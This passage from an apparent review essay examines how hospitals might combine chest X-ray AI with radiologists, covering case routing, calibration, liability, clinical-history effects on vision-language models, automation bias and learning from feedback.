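When a radiologist costs nothing, the learned rule beats showing the prediction to a radiologist in every case by 0.024 for airspace opacity and 0.025 for cardiomediastinal abnormality. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, however, the AI alone scores 0.768, the same as the rule, so sending 51 of the 65 test patients to a radiologist gained nothing over sending none. For airspace opacity, the rule improves on all three fixed choices, but only about ten of the test patients are likely to have had an airspace opacity, and a gain of this size could be due to chance.

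The score has the same weakness as the deviation it comes from. If the test patients were typical, someone who answered 0% for every patient would score about 0.84 for airspace opacity and 0.87 for cardiomediastinal abnormality, higher than any entry in the table. A network trained to maximize this score may not learn who should treat the patients. Agarwal and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their own rule by counting wrong decisions.

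The researchers used only readings made without the clinical history, so their radiologists lacked the one source of information that the AI didn't have. Access to that information is the main reason to send radiologists a case. Adding the history could shift some cases back to them. It could also change whether they should see the AI's prediction, if the prediction makes them neglect the history, as the INSEAD paper suggests. The same training method could give the network the history as an input and also have it select when to show the history to radiologists.

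### Responsibility and incentives

In places like Britain, where software may not evaluate an image by itself, a hospital can't leave 49% of its cases to the AI, however accurate the AI is, so there is no $4.90 gain.

The hospital could still decide when to show the prediction. The experiment suggests showing low predictions and hiding intermediate ones. But a radiologist who knows the policy could infer from a missing prediction that it wasn't low, and that alone might make her suspicious of the image. The fact-checking experiment doesn't support hiding predictions, because people who had to judge every statement themselves did best when they always saw the AI's probability or a simple three-level version of it.

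Agarwal and colleagues leave open who would be liable for errors. If the AI alone clears a patient who turns out to have cancer, no radiologist has made the mistake, and the patient may blame the hospital that chose the rule or the company that sold the software. If the hospital hides some predictions from radiologists, a radiologist who misses a cancer may later learn that the hospital withheld an AI warning. The hospital could defend that policy with statistics about all its patients, but the defence would be hard to make to the patient who was harmed.

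How a hospital uses radiologists' answers can also affect how honestly they give them. A radiologist might exaggerate her probabilities if a formula pooled them with the AI's. She has no such opportunity when cases are divided using only the AI prediction, because her answer doesn't affect who decides the case. This advantage over pooling could weaken over time if the hospital uses her readings to update the rule for dividing cases, since she may then have a reason to perform differently on the kinds of case she would like to keep.

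Dividing cases could also affect radiologists' pay. Most of the radiologists in the experiment worked for companies that pay by the case. If the AI takes the easy X-rays, the remaining ones may need more time, and a fee of $10 would no longer cover it. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI predicted with certainty that it was true than when the predicted probability was 50%. If radiologists behave similarly, a day of uncertain cases will be slower and more tiring than a day of mixed ones. The calculation at $3.60 a minute allows for cases that take longer, but not for the effect of reading only such cases.

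### Showing the AI only to radiologists who gain

A hospital could also divide its radiologists instead of its cases, and show the AI's prediction only to those who read better with it. In the experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, so there seem to be plenty of candidates, but they are difficult to identify in advance.

Yu and colleagues measured how much it would help to show AI predictions only to the radiologists who benefit most from them. They split 136 radiologists at the median by how much the AI had helped them, and adjusted the results for chance variation. Across 15 findings, the average error fell by 0.47 percentage points in the half that benefited more and rose by 0.36 in the other half. Even if a hospital could identify the first half in advance, showing them the predictions would reduce their average error by only about half a percentage point, though withholding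 them from the other half would also avoid the increase in error there.

The characteristics tested as predictors, such as years of experience, did not help identify that half. Radiologists with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07 points, while those with lower predicted gains improved by 0.09. Unaided skill did not predict gains any better, and the radiologists who were best without the AI were generally still the best with it.

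A more hopeful result is Martin's finding that less accurate and better-calibrated radiologists gained more. It covers all 227 radiologists. To predict a radiologist's gain on one patient, Martin measured both traits on other patients, so a single unlucky reading couldn't make a radiologist look both unskilled and easy to help.

The table shows how the gain from the AI changes, in percentage points, when one trait is a standard deviation higher and the other stays the same. Standard errors are in brackets.

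| Readings | Higher accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.69 (0.25) | +0.49 (0.22) |
| Without the clinical history | −0.91 (0.35) | +0.64 (0.34) |
| With the clinical history | −0.51 (0.24) | +0.26 (0.22) |

Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI both with and without the history. The advantage of better calibration is statistically significant only when all the readings are combined. Both relationships look weaker when radiologists have the history, possibly because the history already prevents some of the mistakes that the AI would otherwise have helped correct. But the differences between the last two rows are about as large as their uncertainty, so the history may not affect either relationship.

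The calibration result fits the fact-checking experiment, in which participants gave the AI too little weight almost entirely because they overrated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. A radiologist who knows how often she is wrong should be less likely to make that mistake.

Martin's findings don't flatly contradict those of Yu and colleagues, who measured errors in probabilities and in ranking, while Martin counted yes-or-no answers. When Martin considered accuracy without calibration, its relationship with the gain was half as strong and just missed statistical significance. In a subsample of 140 radiologists that probably resembles the one Yu and colleagues used, neither accuracy nor calibration had a significant relationship with the gain.

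A hospital would struggle to use these results to choose which radiologists should use the AI. The average gain from the AI was 0.52 points. When Martin's estimates are added to that average, a radiologist who is one standard deviation less accurate and one standard deviation better calibrated than average should gain about 1.7 points, and one with the opposite traits should lose about 0.7. Few radiologists are likely to have either combination. The estimates imply that a radiologist who is one standard deviation below average in accuracy is typically about 0.7 standard deviations below average in calibration too. Her lower accuracy raises her expected gain by 0.69 points, but her poorer calibration reduces it by half that amount, so she should gain about 0.9 points.

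To measure either trait, the hospital would also need many unaided readings from each radiologist, on patients for whom it had a reliable answer. Besides deciding who sees the prediction, it could use those readings to correct each radiologist's probabilities or to estimate the weights for pooling them with the AI's. Pooling would let the hospital use the AI even for radiologists who don't gain from seeing its prediction.

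## Whether newer AI and everyday use change the result

The AI in the main experiment was a 2019 algorithm that received only the image, and the radiologists had just learned to use it in a short training session. Some newer models also receive the clinical history, so radiologists have less of an information advantage over them. Radiologists who have worked with an AI for years may also have learned when to trust it.

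### Adding patient data to an X-ray model

The simplest way to give an AI context is to add a few numbers about the patient to the image input. He and Chen (2025) did this in *Enhancing Radiographic Disease Detection with MetaCheX, a Context-Aware Multimodal Model*, using three standard image networks and a large set of chest X-rays from Stanford. A small second network processed the patient data, and a final layer combined its output with the image features to predict five findings. The average AUC rose from 0.855 to 0.882 for one network, from 0.862 to 0.880 for another and from 0.852 to 0.873 for the third.

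The added data contained much less information than a request form. The best network used only age, sex and body mass index, with no symptoms, laboratory results or reason for the examination. With the added data, that network's AUC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with pus or other material) rose from 0.847 to 0.902, but another network's AUC for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.930 to 0.914. He and Chen give no confidence intervals, and they scored the networks against labels taken from radiologists' reports. If radiologists are more willing to report a finding in older patients, a network given the patient's age can learn that habit and score better without detecting more disease.

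An AI that receives only the image may still pick up part of the patient's history from it. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* paired each X-ray that showed a disease with one that didn't, from a patient whose earlier hospital notes suggested nearly the same risk. The image models' accuracy fell substantially on these pairs, where the earlier notes can't be used to tell the two patients apart.

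In a second test, the researchers kept all the patients but gave more weight to those whose notes were misleading. For example, if 10% of patients have a disease, a patient with the disease whose notes suggested a 40% risk counts as 0.10/0.40, or a quarter of a patient. One whose notes suggested a 2% risk counts as 0.10/0.02, or five patients. Accuracy fell in this test too, but by less.

One explanation is that the models partly recognize patients who are already known to be ill. For example, a chest drain shows that someone has treated a collapsed lung. A radiologist who has read the request knows this too, so the AI prediction can overlap with the clinical history as well as with what she sees in the image. Another possible explanation is that high-risk patients' X-rays are harder to read.

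### Models that read the request

Vision-language models take both text and images, so a hospital could give them the request itself. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, adding clinical context raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0% over 1,260 answers, although it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The models' explanations often relied on the patient's symptoms or age, even when these were vague, and didn't name anything in the image. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested ten models on the history alone and then added the images, which raised scores by 23% to 57% on one of its two sets of cases. The models can evidently use both sources, though here radiologists had already picked out the key images for them.

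Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, tested how incorrect clinical text affects models' answers. Ten models chose one of 12 labels for each of 240 chest X-rays. They were given no clinical indication (the reason for the examination), the real one, or one that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a different finding.

| Clinical indication | GPT-5.5, correct answers | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
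| None | 30.4% | 23.7% |
| Real | 37.1% | 29.9% |
| Misleading | 27.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the models gained about six points from a real indication and lost about as much from a misleading one. With misleading indications, they changed 46% of the answers they had got right from the image alone, and in nearly two thirds of the new errors they chose the finding the text suggested. But they also changed 31% of their right answers when given real indications, so much of the switching may come from unstable answers rather than reliance on the text. The models also had to answer with a single letter. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 switched less often when Lee and colleagues warned it about possible conflicts.

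Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found a much larger effect. They asked eight models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the image and text, 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. When the text came from a patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite, its accuracy fell to 18%. Telling the models to prioritize the image made little difference.

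This result may have little bearing on request forms, because Restrepo and colleagues describe the text sometimes as clinical history and sometimes as the radiology report. A report would nearly give away the answer, and anyone who trusted it would fail when it belonged to another patient. The best models did cope well with irrelevant text. Adding five invented earlier reports, including one on a knee and one on a wrist, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%.

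Newer models may well do better on all these tests, but none of the tests involved radiologists. A model that uses the history well could still worsen the judgment of a radiologist who has also read it.

One hospital trial comes closer to that situation. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, tested a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, and put key facts from the patient's history into its prompts. They randomly assigned six junior radiologists to work with or without its drafts. For each of 297 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and both had the full history. Experts gave the reports written with the AI an average rating of 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for the others. The radiologists using the AI were also 18.5% faster.

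They also diagnosed pneumonia more often, in 55.2% of cases compared with 36.4%, although both groups read the same patients' X-rays. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. Double counting could have the same effect. If the prompt mentions a fever and the draft includes pneumonia, a radiologist who also knows about the fever may take the draft as confirmation. The trial can't separate these explanations because no group used the AI without the history. With only three radiologists in each group, personal habits could also explain some of the difference.

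### When the AI knows about the fever too

The earlier patient with a fever, a bad cough and a faint shadow had starting odds of pneumonia of 0.25, a probability of 20%. His history and X-ray together raised that probability to 60%. If an AI has the history as well as the X-ray, and judges both exactly as the radiologist does, its prediction gives her no new information and she should stay at 60%.

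The table shows her final assessment if she treats the AI prediction as independent evidence. The last column uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for her own reading.

| What the AI receives | AI prediction | Likelihood ratio she infers | Her answer with full weights | Her answer with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 27% | 1.5 | 69% | 61% |
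| X-ray and history | 60% | 6 | 90% | 69% |

When the AI has the history, the radiologist's error grows from 9 points to 30 with full weights, and from about 1 point to 9 with the estimated weights. Signal dependence neglect therefore causes a larger error, and her tendency to underweight the AI offsets a smaller share of that error.

A wrong request makes this worse. If the fever and cough belong to another patient, the right answer is 27%. An image-only AI would give that number, which might prompt the radiologist to check the request. An AI given the same request would produce 60% and seem to confirm her mistake.

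Giving the AI the history can still be worthwhile. The AI may go through years of records that a radiologist has no time to open, so its prediction may tell her something new. A pooling formula can allow for the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's, provided the hospital re-estimates the formula's weights for the new AI. Letting the AI decide some cases alone also becomes safer, because it can take the history into account, and there is less reason to send cases to a radiologist.

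In some recent studies, the AI's suggestions depend on what the reader reports seeing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes an experiment in which readers wrote down what they saw on 40 brain scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. The suggestions were more accurate when the descriptions were better. Such an AI can help a novice recall which diseases fit the findings, but it can't check whether she saw them correctly. If she overlooks a lesion, the AI has no information about it, so its agreement with her provides no evidence about what she missed.

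Language models also explain their answers, which may make double counting harder to notice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten readers judged 100 chest cases with advice from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Both models received clinical data. GPT-5 also had a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o had the images and was right in 27%. The gap doesn't show how much the descriptions helped, because the models differed too.

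Better explanations lowered the odds of a reader rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong tumour diagnosis that came with a persuasive explanation. An explanation that focuses on the patient's symptoms can seem to add support even when the reader has already taken those symptoms into account. The study didn't test this, because no reader saw advice made without the clinical data.

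### What radiologists' reports still add

Whether a radiologist still contributes something can be measured without asking her to work with the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define her contribution as the improvement that an ideal decision-maker could get from her report:

value added by the report = best expected score with the AI prediction and the report − best expected score with the AI prediction alone

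Swapping the two sources gives the value the AI adds to the report. To measure added value, Guo and colleagues train one algorithm to predict the outcome from both sources and another to do so from only one, then compare their scores.

They applied this to five image models and to radiologists' ordinary written reports on the same chest X-rays. The outcome was whether a blood test showed signs of heart strain or damage, so the correct answers didn't depend on a panel of radiologists. Combining the reports with any of the five models gave more information about the outcome than either gave alone.

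So radiologists and image models each pick up something the other misses, at least about the heart. But the radiologists probably had the history when they wrote their reports, while the models had only the image. Some of what the reports added could be history that a newer AI would read directly. Researchers could test this by giving the history to both sides of the comparison, as Irwig and colleagues did with mammograms and ultrasound. The blood tests also cover only a small part of what a chest X-ray is for. And an ideal decision-maker may get much more out of the two sources than a radiologist would.

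In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tested whether people benefit more from an AI that uses information they lack. They asked 421 members of the public to guess house prices with help from one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, and the other used only features that people understood. The first reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points and the second by almost as much, 6.0 points. When people also saw an explanation that highlighted where the AI had information they lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. Radiologists might likewise need to be shown which part of a prediction is new to them.

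### Five years with an AI for blood clots

The radiologists in the main experiment used the AI for a few sessions at most. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied what happened when a large academic health system introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. Eight sites started using the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area.

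In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots the AI detected. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Overall, the radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because each found a clot in only about one scan in ten, and two readers reporting clots at random at those rates would agree on about 81% of scans.

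More agreement doesn't prove that radiologists got better at combining the AI's answer with their own. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 85 show a real clot.

| Period | Flags rejected | Real clots rejected | False alarms accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second year, rejecting at random | 12 | 10 | 13 | 23 |

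These numbers are invented, but both versions of the second year fit the observed fall in rejections. In one, radiologists have learned to tell when the AI is wrong. In the other, they mostly defer to it and make more errors than before.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that learning and automation bias are both possible explanations, and that hospitals may also encourage agreement because they fear being sued over a missed clot. The group of radiologists also changed over the years, sites joined at different times, and the developer improved the software's interface. The average could therefore have fallen even if no radiologist changed her mind much.

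The outcomes don't show whether the radiologists or the AI were right when they disagreed. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% after, and mortality was about the same. Repeat scans might help answer this, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

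How radiologists used the alerts also suggests that people who rarely look at the AI's evidence can agree with it as often as people who frequently do. Radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's preview image for 8% of its alerts agreed with its detections 81% of the time, as did those who did so for 45% of alerts. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed 91% of the time.

The researchers didn't vary the clinical history. Every scan in the study was for a suspected clot, and radiologists could consult the request both before and after the AI was introduced, so the results don't show whether they came to use the history less. The data might help answer this because they include symptoms, recent surgery and D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out clots. If radiologists keep using the history, they should reject the AI's detections more often in patients whose records make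 a clot unlikely. If that pattern weakened as radiologists rejected fewer detections overall, that would suggest they were relying on the AI in place of the history.

### Learning from feedback

Radiologists can learn how to weigh an AI's predictions only if they find out when it was right, and most experiments don't tell them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI in many fields. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten studies gave feedback on the right answers.

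Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do slightly worse without feedback, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better with it, by 0.12. The evidence for this difference is tentative, and since none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, something else about those ten studies could explain it.

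People can at least learn to correct for an AI's misstated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was, judged whether its answer was right, and then found out immediately. They improved steadily when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Similar feedback might have helped the radiologists in the main experiment, where the AI's probabilities were too high. But the participants in *Learning to Trust* had no opinion of their own to combine with the AI's, so that study doesn't show that feedback would correct signal dependence neglect.

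That error should be harder to unlearn. In the earlier invented example, the radiologist's own estimate was 30%, the AI prediction was 50%, and the right answer was 25%. She can learn the right answer only from patients with the same pair of estimates. After 40 such patients, the share who turned out to have an opacity would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, too large to distinguish 25% from 30%. If she sorts her own estimates and the AI's into five bands each, she has 25 combinations to learn, and a software update could make her start again. A pooling formula has the same problem, but it can use cases from every radiologist in the hospital.

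Radiologists also get little feedback in daily practice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on a language model after seeing the right answers for a few rounds, but notes that such prompt and clear feedback is probably rare outside the laboratory. Without such feedback, participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* showed no overall learning. Radiologists may never hear what happened to a patient, and they are especially unlikely to learn about findings that both they and the AI missed.

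A hospital could instead build a training set from old cases with reliable answers, have radiologists read the cases with and without the AI prediction, and show the radiologists their results for each combination. No trial in radiology seems to have tested whether this corrects how they weigh the AI prediction.

### Which results depend on the 2019 algorithm

The benefit of the history in readings made without AI does not depend on the algorithm, and neither does the evidence that the history guides a radiologist's search. Three other results depend on the particular AI tested: it outperformed 78% of radiologists, its predictions in the middle of the scale did harm, and it should decide 49% of airspace opacity cases alone. Its inflated probabilities may have caused some of the harm, so showing radiologists the predictions of a better-calibrated AI could do less harm. A hospital would have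 to measure all three results again for the system it uses.

Signal dependence neglect is more likely to persist, since people make the same error outside medicine and an AI that also uses the clinical history gives radiologists more information to double-count. Automation neglect is less certain to persist. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also on breast imaging, advanced residents followed wrong advice much less often than beginners.

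These readers gave wrong suggestions far more weight than an estimate of 0.26 would predict. However, they saw a suggested category without a probability, which may have made it harder to adjust their judgments only partway toward the AI's. The first ten suggestions may also have led them to trust the AI too much, which is a risk whenever a radiologist's early experience with a system happens to go well.

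Researchers could run a newer AI on the public data from the main experiment, with and without the history, and calculate how much the existing unaided readings add to each version. To find out whether radiologists double-count the history, researchers would need new readings made with the new predictions on the screen.
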